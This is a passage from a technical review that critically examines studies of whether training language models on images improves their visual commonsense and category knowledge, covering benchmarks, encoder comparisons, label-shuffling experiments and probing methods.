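Yang and colleagues do not report d, but 0.3 is a reasonable guess. With 1,400 questions, the standard error would then be 1.5 points, so a single pair would need a difference of about 2.9 points to be distinguishable from chance. Only the Vicuna pair has a larger difference. The test would need about 4,400 questions, three times as many as it has, for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 2.3 points in one pair.

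The four pairs together are more informative. All four differences were positive, which would happen one time in 16 if visual training had no effect and the pairs were independent. This is suggestive but not conclusive, and the pairs are not fully independent because they share the same questions. The result is compatible with no effect or a small one, but rules out a large one. Going from 7 to 72 billion parameters raised the instruction-trained Qwen2's score by 14.5 points without any pictures, about six times the average gain from visual training.

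The average gain was 2.7 points on visual questions and 1.4 on questions about the other senses, but the Vicuna pair improved twice as much on the other senses as on vision. If pictures had taught these models how things look, we would expect the gains to be mostly on the visual questions. LLaVA-1.6 may simply be better than Vicuna at answering multiple-choice questions.

PerceptualQA is also an imperfect test of visual commonsense. Three of its five groups of visual questions are about folding shapes, rotating symbols and moving parts of the body, which are hard because they require imagining a change. The group closest to ViComTe is about the colours of animals and plants. All four vision-language models were ahead in that group, by 1.0 to 4.5 points, but it has only 200 questions, so this is weaker evidence than the overall result.

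Training on text can raise these scores much more. Yang and colleagues trained GPT-4o mini on 1,120 of the questions, and its accuracy on the other 280 rose from 58.2% to 79.3%. On questions comparing colours, it rose from 57.1% to 100%. The model may partly have learned the patterns of the questions, since a lighter form of the same method did not improve three 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 models.

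Another test by Yang and colleagues, SensoryVec, compares a model's internal vectors for words. It contains 349 groups of three words, such as "small", "little" and "big", and a model passes if its vector for "small" is closer to "little" than to "big". In four of the pairs with large language models, the two models' scores differed by less than one point. BERT scored 72.2%, and VisualBERT, which builds on it, scored 64.2%. But a model can fail this test and still distinguish "small" from "big", because opposites occur in much the same sentences and so can have similar vectors.

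### Category knowledge and its use

A higher score can come from added knowledge or from better use of existing knowledge. In *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two for knowledge of categories, such as the fact that a dog is a mammal.

Qin and colleagues turned the labels on photographs into written descriptions. A description might mention a dog on a yellow surfboard, and the model would be asked whether the scene contains any mammals. To answer, it has to find the dog in the description and connect it to the hypernym "mammal". The model was also asked about four categories that were not in the scene, such as fruit, and got credit only if all five answers were right. Random guessing would succeed about 3% of the time. The test had 148,020 questions, none with a picture.

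The vision-language model did better in six of seven matched pairs, all except LLaVA-1.5, which did worse than Vicuna. Several of the vision-language models had trained on questions about this collection of photographs, so Qin and colleagues checked whether they had memorized the answers. Without the descriptions, accuracy on single questions was between 49% and 60%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so memorization can't explain much of the result.

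Three further analyses suggest that the models' knowledge of categories had barely changed:

- Direct questions. Qin and colleagues asked 1,380 questions such as "Is it true that a cat is a feline?" Most of the pairs did equally well.
- The arrangement of concepts. For each model, they measured the similarity between the vectors for every two concepts, using the vectors with which the model chooses its next word. Within a pair, the two sets of similarities had a correlation of at least 0.95. Both models also agreed about equally well with WordNet, a database that arranges nouns by category.
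- Individual words. They measured how much closer a word's embedding was to the names of its categories than to those of other categories. In no pair was this difference larger for the vision-language model.

Two other analyses concern the use of that knowledge, and Qin and colleagues carried them out only on Qwen2.5 and its vision-language version. At each layer, they measured how similar the vector for "dog" in the description was to the vector for "mammal" in the question, and subtracted its similarity to the closest of the four wrong categories. Call the result Δ. They then fitted

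log [ p / (1 − p) ] = a + bΔ

where p is the probability that the model answers correctly. A larger b means that the model's success depends more closely on whether it has connected the dog to the mammal. In most layers, b was larger for the vision-language model. They also took the model's final vector for the whole question, reduced it to two numbers, and looked for a straight line that separates questions about a true category from questions about a wrong one. The separation was cleaner in the vision-language model.

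The evidence that knowledge stayed the same is more convincing than the account of what changed. The two analyses of use show only a correlation, and they cover a single pair, which Qin and colleagues chose because its gap was large. The trend in b also became much weaker when the researchers used the average of the four wrong categories instead of the closest one. To keep the right answer constant, they used only questions whose answer is "no". A model that leans towards "no" would do well on these questions without understanding categories any better.

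Two of the seven pairs raise another doubt because they compare Llama 3.1 with the Llama 3.2 vision models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta kept the language model frozen when it trained such systems. If the same is true of the released versions, their answers to text-only prompts should be identical to Llama 3.1's. Any gain would then have to come from the prompt, the software or new layers that remain active without an image. One of these pairs was also the only one whose scores on direct questions clearly differed. This does not affect the other pairs, but it shows that factors other than learned knowledge can produce a difference.

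Qin and colleagues also tested whether pictures might help more with categories whose members look alike, such as equines, than with categories whose members have little visible in common, such as vertebrates. The vision-language model was more accurate for categories whose members look alike (a slope of 0.52, with a standard error of 0.19). The text-only model's slope was 0.23, which was not significantly different from zero. The idea is plausible, but these results don't establish it, because the difference between the two slopes is not significant (0.29, with a standard error of about 0.25).

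A simpler explanation is that visual training gives the model a lot of practice at answering questions about what is in a scene. The text-only tests use the same kind of question, with a written description in place of the picture. The model could get better at such questions without learning anything about dogs or mammals from the pictures.

### Comparison with human readers

Another approach tests whether visual training makes a model process text more like people do. In *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) used brain scans and eye-tracking data recorded while about 50 people read 148 sentences from science articles. The models received the same sentences without pictures.

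Readers' eyes often jump back to an earlier word, for example to resolve an ambiguity. Wu and colleagues predicted how often people made each jump from the strength of a model's attention between the two words. They fitted the prediction on four articles and tested it on a fifth. The vision-language versions of Qwen2 and DeepSeek predicted the jumps slightly better than the text-only originals (p = 0.007 and 0.002). Idefics2 did not differ significantly from Mistral, the model it builds on. Idefics2's developers had trained only small additions to Mistral's weights, and its internal vectors had changed the least.

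For brain activity, there was no overall difference in any pair. Wu and colleagues then looked at whether the difference depended on how visual a sentence is, using people's ratings of how strongly each word relates to sight. For each reader and sentence s, they fitted

D(s) = α + βV(s) + γL(s)

where D is the advantage of the vision-language model in predicting brain activity, V is the visual strength of the sentence, and L corrects for its length. The slope β was positive for Qwen2 and DeepSeek and about zero for Idefics2. In the fifth of the sentences with the lowest visual strength, the vision-language version of Qwen2 did slightly worse than the original (by 0.0014 on a scale close to that of a correlation), and in the most visual fifth slightly better (by 0.0030).

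The advantage in predicting brain activity appeared only for more visual sentences, but the advantage in predicting eye movements was not limited to them. Both advantages are tiny, and Wu and colleagues had decided to treat differences in brain prediction below 0.01 as practically zero. By that standard, even the advantage for the most visual sentences is zero. In a smaller pair from the Qwen2 family, the slope was no longer significant. Even a clear result would not show that a model had learned the colour or shape of anything, because the tests measure how similar its attention patterns are to human reading.

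### Differences within a matched pair

The two models in a matched pair share their starting weights, but training on images is rarely the only difference between them. According to Wu and colleagues, Qwen2-VL trained on about 1.4 trillion further tokens of text and images, and DeepSeek-VL on about 400 billion. Much of this was text, so any change could come from the added text instead of the images. The experiments with captions show that the right kind of text can greatly improve a model's answers to visual questions.

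The paired models can also differ in instruction training. One of Qin and colleagues' pairs compared Molmo, a vision-language model trained to follow instructions, with the original Qwen2, which was not, and this pair had one of the two largest gains. Yang and colleagues also compared an instruction-trained model, Qwen2-VL 7B, with the basic version of Qwen2. But the instruction-trained version of Qwen2 scored lower than the basic one, so using it instead would have raised the gain from 1.6 points to 3.2.

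Visual training can raise or lower the accuracy of the same starting model. LLaVA-1.5 was less accurate than Vicuna, its starting model, in the study of categories, while LLaVA-1.6 was more accurate than Vicuna in PerceptualQA. The training data and the questions both differ, and when effects are this small, either difference could turn a gain into a loss. The two results therefore do not amount to a disagreement about whether pictures teach language models anything.

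### Vision as a target during text training

Most of the vision-language models above learned by predicting words, usually with an image in the input. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Helps Reasoning in Language Models*, propose a different use of images, in which no picture ever enters the language model. While the language model trains on ordinary text, it also reads a batch of short captions, and a frozen vision encoder processes the matching images. The training objective then includes a term for how similarly the two networks arrange the batch:

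L = L_text + λ Σ [1 − S(H_v, H_l)]

L_text is the usual next-word prediction error. H_v and H_l are the vectors from the vision encoder and the language model, S measures their similarity on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets the weight of the new term. One version of S compares the pattern of relations among each model's vectors. If the images of two dogs get similar vectors, the method pushes the vectors for their captions closer together too. Huh and colleagues had observed agreement between vision and language models, and this method makes it a goal of training.

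Gan and colleagues call the method cross-modal alignment regularisation. The vision encoder is no longer needed after training, which leaves an ordinary language model with different weights. A small GPT-2 trained from scratch this way scored 1.2 points higher on average over six text benchmarks. They also fine-tuned seven larger models and tested each on six commonsense and mathematics benchmarks. With the similarity measure just described, accuracy rose in 37 of 42 comparisons, by about 0.5 points on average. The largest gains were on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, for example, rose from 41.6% to 43.3%.

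The controls deal with the caption problem better than those in most earlier studies. When Gan and colleagues replaced the trained vision encoder with one that had random weights, the captions stayed the same but the benefit was smaller, so something the encoder had learned from images must have contributed. They did not report what happens when the target is a second text model, which would show whether the useful information has to be visual or whether any well-trained network could serve as a guide.

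None of Gan and colleagues' benchmarks covers colour, shape, material or size. They describe cases where the method seemed to help with problems that call for a mental picture, such as where to tie a string to pull a child's swing, but they present these as tentative. A test like ViComTe or ImageNetVC could show whether the method gives a language model more visual facts.

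## Training experiments that swap the encoder or withhold words

When a frozen system calls a pictured crow a bird, the answer alone doesn't show how much its encoder, adapter and language model each contributed. Two experiments come closer to separating their contributions. In LiMBeR, Merullo and colleagues kept the language model fixed and swapped the encoder. An encoder trained without any language conveyed roughly what kind of animal a picture showed, but seldom enough detail for the language model to name the animal. Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, withheld category words such as "bird" from the projector's training. The system could still recognise birds, which suggests that the frozen language model supplied the category.

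### Three encoders and one language model

Merullo and colleagues chose encoders whose training had involved different amounts of language. BEIT learned to fill in hidden parts of images, without labels. NF-ResNet-50 learned to sort images into 1,000 classes that correspond to English nouns in WordNet. CLIP learned to match images with whole captions. For each encoder, the researchers trained only the linear map into GPT-J, on about three million captioned images.

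The table shows the main results. The caption score is CIDEr on COCO, a set of everyday photographs, and the last column is accuracy on VQAv2 with four worked examples.

| Encoder | Image vectors | Caption score | Animals named (%) | Properties shared by wrong guesses | VQAv2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (blind) | 0 | – | – | – | 36.99 |
| NF-ResNet, untrained | 2 | 4.8 | 0.4 | – | 37.43 |
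| BEIT | 196 | 22.3 | 13 | 0.62 | 31.72 |
| NF-ResNet | 2 | 36.2 | 43 | 0.68 | 39.17 |
| CLIP | 144 | 54.9 | 59 | 0.59 | 40.34 |
| BEIT, then trained on class labels | 196 | 51.0 | – | – | – |

Captions and naming both improve as the encoder's training includes more language, but the encoders also differ in architecture, training images and number of image vectors. Merullo and colleagues did not control the number of vectors. They argue that it should matter little because Frozen worked about equally well with different numbers, but Frozen was tested with only one to four vectors, which is little evidence about 196. The linear maps also differ in size, with 4.2 million weights for BEIT, 12.6 million for CLIP and 16.8 million for NF-ResNet.

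The model in the last row of the table is the best control for these differences. It has the same architecture, prefix length and image collection as BEIT, but was also trained on class labels. Its caption score was more than double BEIT's and close to CLIP's. The lack of labels, not the prefix length, therefore explains most of BEIT's weakness at captioning. Merullo and colleagues report no animal or question-answering results for this model, so the control doesn't cover the other columns.

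### Names and properties

For the animal test, Merullo and colleagues generated captions for 37,000 pictures of 50 kinds of animal and counted a caption as correct if it contained the animal's name. The dataset records which of 85 properties each animal has, such as claws, stripes or living in the jungle. For each animal, the researchers found the wrong animal that the captions named most often and calculated the proportion of properties the two share. If the captions call a squirrel a rabbit, for example, the two animals still have in common that they are small and furry.

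BEIT's wrong guesses shared about as many properties with the right animal as the other encoders' wrong guesses did. Merullo and colleagues conclude that all three encoders convey visual properties about equally well, but that only those trained with some language reliably convey the categories that words name. This makes sense because BEIT learned by filling in hidden patches of images. Filling in a patch of fur requires information about texture and shape, but gives little reason to distinguish two similar animals just because English has different words for them.

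The naming scores are probably too low for all the encoders. The scoring program looked up one word at a time, which probably explains why no system got credit for naming a polar bear, even though CLIP's captions of polar bears scored 0.96 out of 1 for closeness to the right animal. This affects the totals more than the ranking. BEIT named 16% of giraffes and no raccoons, while CLIP named 100% and 95%.

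The evidence on properties is weaker. The researchers inferred the properties from the names in the captions. The three figures for wrong guesses come from different pictures, since CLIP made fewer mistakes, presumably on harder cases. There is also no figure for how many properties two randomly chosen animals share.

Merullo and colleagues do give such a baseline for another measure, which uses WordNet's tree of categories:

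s(a, b) = 2 d(c) / (d(a) + d(b))

Here d is the depth of a category in the tree, and c is the most specific category that contains both a and b. Wrong captions scored 0.80 for BEIT, 0.81 for NF-ResNet and 0.79 for CLIP, only slightly above the 0.76 for a randomly chosen animal. The random score is high because all 50 animals are mammals, so any two of them share a fairly specific category.

BEIT does better on a third measure. For each animal, the researchers took the captions of all its pictures, averaged the property lists of every animal those captions mentioned, and checked whether the true properties ranked highest. A perfect ranking scores 1. The average scores were 0.71 for random animals, 0.89 for BEIT, 0.96 for NF-ResNet and 0.98 for CLIP. A caption that names the correct animal also supplies the correct properties, so part of the difference between encoders repeats the naming result.

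The scores for animals that BEIT rarely or never named are more informative. BEIT scored 0.81 for rhinoceroses, against 0.48 for random animals, and 0.70 for walruses, against 0.39. It did no better than random for chimpanzees (0.83 against 0.86) or bats (0.58 against 0.59). BEIT evidently conveyed that an animal was large or lived in water, but not the properties of every animal. This fits a plot of the encoders' features, in which BEIT's most distinct cluster consisted of animals that live in water.

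In *Seeing What Tastes Good*, Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025) tested more directly whether image-only encoders contain information about the properties of objects. For each of 278 properties, they trained a linear classifier to predict from a frozen model's vectors which of 1,854 kinds of object have that property. Each score is the classifier's F1, a measure of accuracy out of 100, minus the F1 that guessing would achieve. Two encoders trained only on images, Swin-V2 and DINOv2, scored 47.0 and 44.5. CLIP scored 48.4, the text-only language model Gemma 49.8, and an untrained encoder 15.4.

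Language supervision therefore adds little to how well a linear classifier can predict properties from an encoder's features. But Oneata and colleagues point out that the classifiers may not have learned the properties themselves. A photograph can't show that something tastes good, yet the classifier can predict it by recognising food. The same problem affects LiMBeR's animal test, where a system that recognises a sea animal gets credit for recognising flippers.

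### Why BEIT did worse than no image

On VQAv2 with four examples, GPT-J answered 36.99% of the questions correctly without images and 31.72% with image features from BEIT. Merullo and colleagues suggest that BEIT's features don't correspond well to the categories words express, so the language model can't use them to answer questions. The results by question type suggest this is only part of the explanation. The table shows accuracy in percent by the questions' opening words.

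| Question | Blind | Untrained NF-ResNet | BEIT | NF-ResNet | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What animal is | 10.2 | 10.8 | 16.8 | 28.6 | 63.6 |
| What sport is | 22.0 | 24.9 | 36.6 | 36.7 | 67.6 |
| What room is | 15.0 | 19.9 | 24.0 | 39.3 | 65.9 |
| What color is the | 30.5 | 33.1 | 28.9 | 34.0 | 40.3 |
| How many | 33.6 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 34.8 | 23.3 |
| Is the | 64.1 | 64.8 | 58.9 | 64.6 | 61.1 |

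Images encoded by BEIT did help with animals, sports and rooms. BEIT matched NF-ResNet on sports, perhaps because a snowy slope or green pitch is enough to identify many sports. It lost points mainly on counting and yes-or-no questions, which are very common in VQAv2.

CLIP also did worse than the blind model on those two kinds of question, while NF-ResNet did not. Prefix length, which was not controlled, may have contributed to this difference. A prompt with four examples contains five images, which makes 980 image vectors for BEIT, 720 for CLIP and 10 for NF-ResNet. Hundreds of unfamiliar vectors between the examples may make it harder for a frozen language model to pick up the expected form of answer. BEIT's accuracy fell from 34.35% with one example to 31.72% with four, which is consistent with each extra image doing some harm. A version of MAGMA with CLIP's 144 vectors and trained layers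 inside the language model had almost no such losses, so a long prefix need not be a problem if the language model can adapt to it.

Colour is the property in this table closest to visual commonsense, and some encoders conveyed it better than others. Images encoded with CLIP raised accuracy by about ten points over the blind model. NF-ResNet was only 0.9 points better than an untrained encoder, and BEIT was worse than no image. BEIT's features may still contain colour, since BEIT did poorly on the task in general, which could hide a small benefit. But LiMBeR's finding about properties concerns broad traits of animals and doesn't extend to reading an object's colour.

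### Does an encoder need language?

CLIP learned from far more images than most image-only encoders, so its advantage may not come from language. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed this difference in *Data or Language Supervision* by training two encoders with the same architecture on the same ten million images, one using CLIP's method with captions and the other using DINO's method with images alone.

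CLIP and DINO were about equally good at general classification, scoring 65.8% and 66.4% on ImageNet. CLIP was much better at telling apart models of car (74.7% against 54.1%) and species of bird (52.3% against 43.0%), though slightly worse at flowers. Captions seem to help most where similar-looking things have different names, which fits LiMBeR's results. Liu and colleagues also looked for pairs of images that one encoder rated as similar and the other did not. CLIP tended to group images by the kind of object or the text in them, while DINO responded more to colour and style.

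The two encoders gave nearly identical results on general questions when connected to a language model (46.2% for CLIP and 46.0% for DINO). CLIP was clearly ahead only on reading text in images (47.5% to 40.0%). These differences are far smaller than the one LiMBeR found between BEIT and CLIP, but the results come from LLaVA-1.5, whose training also changes the language model.

Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, made the same comparison with two billion images and encoders of one to seven billion parameters. CLIP's average over 16 question-answering benchmarks largely stopped improving at three billion parameters, while the image-only encoder kept improving and overtook CLIP at five billion. The variety of images also mattered, since larger encoders trained only on ImageNet did no better than smaller ones.

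*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model? (2026)* cites this result as evidence that visual representations do not need language supervision. The result disproves a strong reading of LiMBeR, that only an encoder trained with language can support detailed answers. However, Fan and colleagues tuned the language model after training the projector, so the result may not hold for a model that stays frozen.

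*LatentLens* provides a more recent comparison in which only a three-layer projector was trained. Its versions of CLIP and DINOv2 divide an image into the same number of patches, so prefix length does not affect the comparison between them. A judge model rated the captions from 1 to 10. Systems with CLIP or a similar encoder, SigLIP, averaged 6.8, and those with DINOv2 averaged 4.4. The language-supervised encoders still did better, but they had also been trained on more images.

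### Where the words come from

An image-only encoder has never processed the word "horse", so the projector or the frozen language model must connect a picture of a horse to the word. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) investigated where this happens in LiMBeR's combination of BEIT and GPT-J.

The researchers first looked up the five vocabulary entries closest to each image vector. These words matched the images no better than words found from random vectors. On a measure of how well text fits an image, the two sets scored 19.17 and 19.22, while GPT-J's captions scored 23.62. The researchers then searched GPT-J's feed-forward layers for individual units that contributed to a caption's first noun. One unit responded to horses and made words such as "horses", "racing" and "ponies" more probable.

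To test whether such units matter, Schwettmann and colleagues switched off the 6,400 with the highest estimated contribution, about 1.4% of the total. The probability of the noun fell by 80% on average, while switching off the same number of random units in the same layers had little effect. GPT-J formed these units while training on text alone. The linear map evidently produces vectors that activate them, and the frozen language model turns their activity into words.

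*LatentLens* challenges the inference by Schwettmann and colleagues that image vectors have no interpretable meaning when they enter the language model. It found that these input vectors are most similar to the vectors words have in the middle layers, often layers 8 to 16, so a search of the vocabulary table would miss the resemblance. This was true even for DINOv2, and replacing the projector with a linear map made little difference. The projector may therefore do more of the translation than the earlier study suggested, although it does so by mapping image vectors to representations the language model had already formed.

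Neither study shows which facts the language model contributed. LiMBeR uses web captions, as is common practice, but captions contain both specific names and general categories. If a system calls a pictured crow a bird, it may have learned this from captions that used "bird" for crows. Ruling this out requires removing the word from the training data.

### Learning "crow" and being asked about "bird"

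Xu and colleagues used 17,336 photographs of 1,216 kinds of object, grouped under 53 hypernyms such as "bird", "tool" and "vegetable". They trained a two-layer projector between DINOv2 and small versions of the language model Qwen3, keeping both networks frozen. Each training example pairs a photograph with a yes-or-no question.

In the strictest version of the experiment, the projector's training data pair a photograph of a crow, for example, with the question "Is there a crow in this image?", answered "yes", and with similar questions about other specific things, answered "no". No training question mentions birds or any other hypernym. Training adjusts the projector until its image vectors make the frozen language model answer correctly.

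The test then pairs a new photograph of a crow with the question "Is there a bird in this image?" DINOv2 can't supply the word "bird" because it learned without text or labels, and the projector's training never included the word. But the language model has learned from text that crows are birds. It will answer correctly if the image vectors activate enough of what it has learned about crows, and not just a "yes" to the training question.

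Xu and colleagues score the answers by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", so that a system can't do well by always giving the more common answer. For "mammal", the correct answer is "yes" to 332 questions and "no" to 149. A system that always says "yes" gets an F1 of 81.7 for "yes" and 0 for "no", which average to 40.8. Tossing a coin would give about 48.

The systems scored above chance on photographs they had not been trained on, even with every hypernym withheld. The system using the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, the largest model tested, scored 78.4, compared with 39.2 for always giving the more common answer. Versions of Llama 3.2 gave similar results.

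Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models whose weights were random. Training the projector was still enough for these systems to answer questions about specific things such as crows, so that task requires no knowledge from text. But when training included no hypernyms, the systems scored close to chance on questions about them. This is the clearest evidence that the language model's text training, rather than the projector or DINOv2, supplied the link from "crow" to "bird".

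The researchers also tried removing only some of the evidence. In one series, they might remove "bird" from the questions about crows but keep it for parrots. In another, they removed all positive examples of a hypernym, but it could still appear in questions whose answer was "no". The systems with trained language models did better than chance at every level of removal.

Replacing DINOv2 with SigLIP, which learned from images and text together, made no significant difference (p = 0.45), but three training runs per setting are too few to show that the encoders are equally good. The result is compatible with LiMBeR, where the encoder mattered a great deal, because the experiments differed. LiMBeR's systems had to produce an animal's name, and their training captions may have rarely mentioned some animals. Xu and colleagues trained on photographs of every kind of object, with the object's name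 in the question, so their projector could learn distinctions that LiMBeR's may not have learned from captions. DINOv2 is also newer than LiMBeR's BEIT encoder and was trained on about ten times as many images.

### What happens when the labels are shuffled

The language model might apply a simple rule, such as "if there is a crow, there is a bird", to whatever the projector presents as a crow. Xu and colleagues tested this by giving the photographs false labels in two ways:

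- Shuffled within a category, crows might get the label "cardinal" and penguins the label "crow". The photographs under the names of birds are still photographs of birds.
- Shuffled across categories, photographs of kayaks might get the label "crow" and photographs of hummus the label "cardinal". The names still belong to birds, but the photographs have nothing in common.

A simple rule would work equally well in both cases, because the relations between the words have not changed. What changes is the visual coherence of each category, which Xu and colleagues define as the average similarity between its images:

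C = 2 / (n(n − 1)) · Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j

Here n is the number of images in the category, and eᵢ is the average of DINOv2's patch vectors for image i. Coherence averages 0.27 with the true labels. Shuffling within categories leaves it unchanged, and shuffling across categories lowers it to 0.12.

With the 8-billion-parameter model and all hypernyms withheld, shuffling within categories gave a score of 79.8, close to the 78.4 with true labels. Shuffling across categories gave 50.0, about chance, so the systems do not apply the rule to arbitrary images. Coherence also helped to explain which true categories worked best (p < 0.01), but the language model's accuracy on text questions about a hypernym did not (p = 0.96).

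Xu and colleagues attribute this to the language model's sensitivity to the coherence of its input, but the projector could also be the cause. Its training rewards only correct answers about specific things. When similar images have related names, the easiest solution may be to map all birds to vectors close to the language model's representation of birds. When kayaks are called crows, the projector may learn to output vectors that produce the right answers without resembling anything the language model associates with crows.

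The correct answers may also reflect a loose association between crows and birds rather than knowledge that a crow is a kind of bird. The wrong hypernym in each "no" question is a random choice from the list, so for a crow it is usually unrelated, like "furniture". Image vectors that generally resemble words about birds would be enough to reject it. A stricter test would use wrong hypernyms closely associated with the object, such as "nest" for a crow.

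Xu and colleagues also tried to separate coherence from the match between pictures and meanings by swapping the labels of whole categories, so that photographs of vegetables had the names of birds and vice versa. Each category remained coherent, but its pictures no longer matched its names. The score on withheld hypernyms was 51.5, compared with 57.5 for the same amount of correctly labelled data, and the difference was not significant.

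Xu and colleagues regard both scores as above chance because always giving the more common answer would score 34.7. But a baseline that low means "yes" and "no" were nearly balanced, so random guessing would score about 50, which the system with exchanged labels barely exceeded. The experiment used only 20 kinds of object per category, which may have been too few for the effect to appear, so it provides little evidence either way.

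### From yes-or-no questions to captions

The experiment shows that a language model can supply a category that the projector's training never mentioned, but not how often this happens in a system trained on ordinary captions. Those captions often use words like "bird" and "animal", so the system can learn many of these categories directly. The language model's contribution probably matters more for categories that captions seldom mention.

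Captions also provide less systematic training. They may describe a crow as "a black bird on a fence" or leave it out, whereas Xu and colleagues supplied its exact name every time. A caption-trained projector might therefore convey less about unusual objects to the language model. Xu and colleagues used the simpler questions partly because training many times on large caption datasets would have cost too much.

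The method might extend to other kinds of knowledge, but an early attempt failed. Xu and colleagues wanted to withhold "above" from training and test whether a system could work out its meaning from examples of "below". Their systems did not learn to answer even the spatial questions they were trained on, so the experiment could not test generalisation.

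## Where visual information is lost or overruled

When a vision-language model names the wrong colour for a pictured object, the encoder may not have recorded the colour, the adapter may have left it out of the vectors it passes on, or the language model may have received it and still given another answer. BEIT's weakness at naming animals seems to have begun in the encoder. GLM-5.2's failures on reflectance and on questions with several pictures could have begun in any of the three components.

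*Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious* (Dahou, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could identify the feature that makes one object stand out among similar ones. GPT-4o scored 89.2 out of 100 on simple synthetic grids and 47.6 on photographs. Wrong answers alone can't show whether visual information was lost or overruled, so researchers examine the models' internal vectors. They mostly find that more visual information reaches the language model than its answers use. However, most of these studies test models whose language weights changed during visual training, so they are only indirect evidence about frozen designs.

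### Probing the encoder and the adapter

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's internal vectors while leaving the network itself unchanged. Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, averaged all the vectors of an image into one vector z and fitted a linear probe, which in its standard form gives class c the probability

p(c | z) = exp(w_c · z + b_c) / Σₖ exp(wₖ · z + bₖ)

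Training adjusts only the probe's weights, w and b. If a probe on the encoder's features can distinguish dog breeds, those features contain information about breeds. A second probe, on the adapter's output, shows whether the information is still there. If both probes succeed but the full model still names the wrong breed, the language model received the information and failed to use it, perhaps because the adapter delivered it in an unsuitable form.

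A flexible enough probe could learn the task from its training examples even if the features were nearly useless, so Chandhok and colleagues also trained probes on randomly shuffled labels as a control. A probe that does well with the true labels and badly with shuffled ones is probably using information in the features.

The table shows some of their results in percent. BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, a version of BLIP-2 trained to follow instructions, keep their language models frozen, while LLaVA-1.5 does not. Each breed and species score is the average of two tests, one on dogs and one on birds.

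| Task | Model | Probe on encoder | Probe on adapter output | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog breeds and bird species | BLIP-2 | 92.8 | 92.6 | 16.8 |
| | InstructBLIP | 92.9 | 93.3 | 12.5 |
| | LLaVA-1.5 | 92.1 | 88.0 | 27.3 |
| Counting one to four objects | BLIP-2 | 96.6 | 95.3 | 25.0 |
| | InstructBLIP | 96.6 | 95.6 | 82.0 |
| | LLaVA-1.5 | 93.0 | 94.0 | 81.0 |
| Above, below, left or right | BLIP-2 | 50.4 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
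| | InstructBLIP | 50.4 | 57.0 | 26.8 |
| | LLaVA-1.5 | 50.2 | 51.0 | 63.0 |

On breeds and species, the adapters lost at most about four points of accuracy, while the final answers were more than 60 points below the probes. Chandhok and colleagues blame the gap on the joint training of projector and language model, and note that only 0.17% of LLaVA's fine-tuning examples concern dog breeds. Joint training can't explain the equally large gap in BLIP-2, which doesn't use it. A larger language model helped somewhat. Accuracy on dog breeds rose from 31.0% in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-NeXT to 49.4% in the 34-billion-parameter version, while the accuracy of the probe on the encoder stayed at about 91%.

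These gaps overstate how much visual information the language model fails to use. Each probe was trained on labelled examples of the breeds in the test and had only about 15 breeds to choose from. The language model had no such training, so part of the gap measures the benefit of training on the task.

The counting results are more encouraging for frozen designs. BLIP-2 scored 25.0%, the same as guessing, while InstructBLIP scored 82.0%. Probes did equally well on both systems. Training the adapter to follow instructions seems to explain InstructBLIP's higher score, although the two systems may not use the same language model. A frozen language model can evidently report a count of up to four objects if it receives the information in a suitable form.

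Chandhok and colleagues conclude that the encoder loses information about spatial relations. But LLaVA-1.5 answered more questions correctly than the probe on its encoder did, and the 13-billion-parameter version reached 74.0%. Vicuna, its starting language model, scored 25.6% without images, about the same as guessing. The extra accuracy must have come from the images, so the encoder's features must contain more spatial information than the probe detected. The probe probably did not detect it because the features are averaged first, which discards the order of the patches. A low probe score is therefore poor evidence that information is missing.

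In another experiment, they reduced photographs to drawings of edges, which keep the outlines of objects but remove colour and texture. The probe on LLaVA-1.5's encoder became less accurate at naming the objects, falling from 76.9% to 61.3%. Cutting the photographs into patches and shuffling them, which breaks up the outlines, lowered its accuracy only to 72.5%. The model's own answers followed the same pattern. The encoder's features thus depend more on texture than on outline. This may contribute to BLIP-2's failure on ImageNetVC's shape questions, although an encoder can record a shape without relying on it to recognise an object.

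### Near-chance answers from good features

Some visual tasks don't require naming anything. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of vision-language models with a direct readout of their encoders on six such tasks, including judging depth and finding the matching point in a second picture. For the matching task, a readout can pick the candidate point, out of four, whose encoder vector is closest to that of the reference point. The readouts did well, but the full models did far worse, often close to chance. The tested models are open-source, and training models of this type usually changes the language model too.

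Fu and colleagues tested three explanations:

- The visual information might degrade on its way through the model. Probes at every layer were about as accurate as the encoder alone, so it had not.
- The prompt might be unsuitable. They trained one, five or ten extra input vectors to improve it, which helped a little, with almost no further gain after the first few.
- The language model might fail to use the information. They fine-tuned the encoder, the projector and the language model separately, and tuning the language model helped most.

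Before tuning, the models' choices among the options also resembled those they made without a picture. *Hidden in plain sight* therefore concludes that the language model is the main bottleneck and reports that the full system inherits that model's language priors.

Retraining only GLM-5.2's projector, with the language model still frozen, more than doubled its accuracy on visual correspondence, so the language model's weights don't necessarily have to change. Tuning the language model can be expected to help more, even if part of the problem lies elsewhere, because it has far more weights than a projector.

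### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

A probe needs labelled training examples, and its results show only what a new classifier can extract. Researchers also use "lenses", which express an internal vector in the model's own vocabulary.

At the end of a language model, each word w has an output vector u_w. The model scores the word by the product u_w · h_final, where h_final is the vector leaving the last layer. The logit lens applies the same output vectors to the vector h_ℓ at an earlier layer ℓ:

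logit-lens score = u_w · h_ℓ

If "dog" scores higher than "grass" at the position of an image patch, the lens labels that patch "dog". This method can miss information that the vector holds in a form the final output vectors don't match, because later layers may still rotate or otherwise transform the vector.

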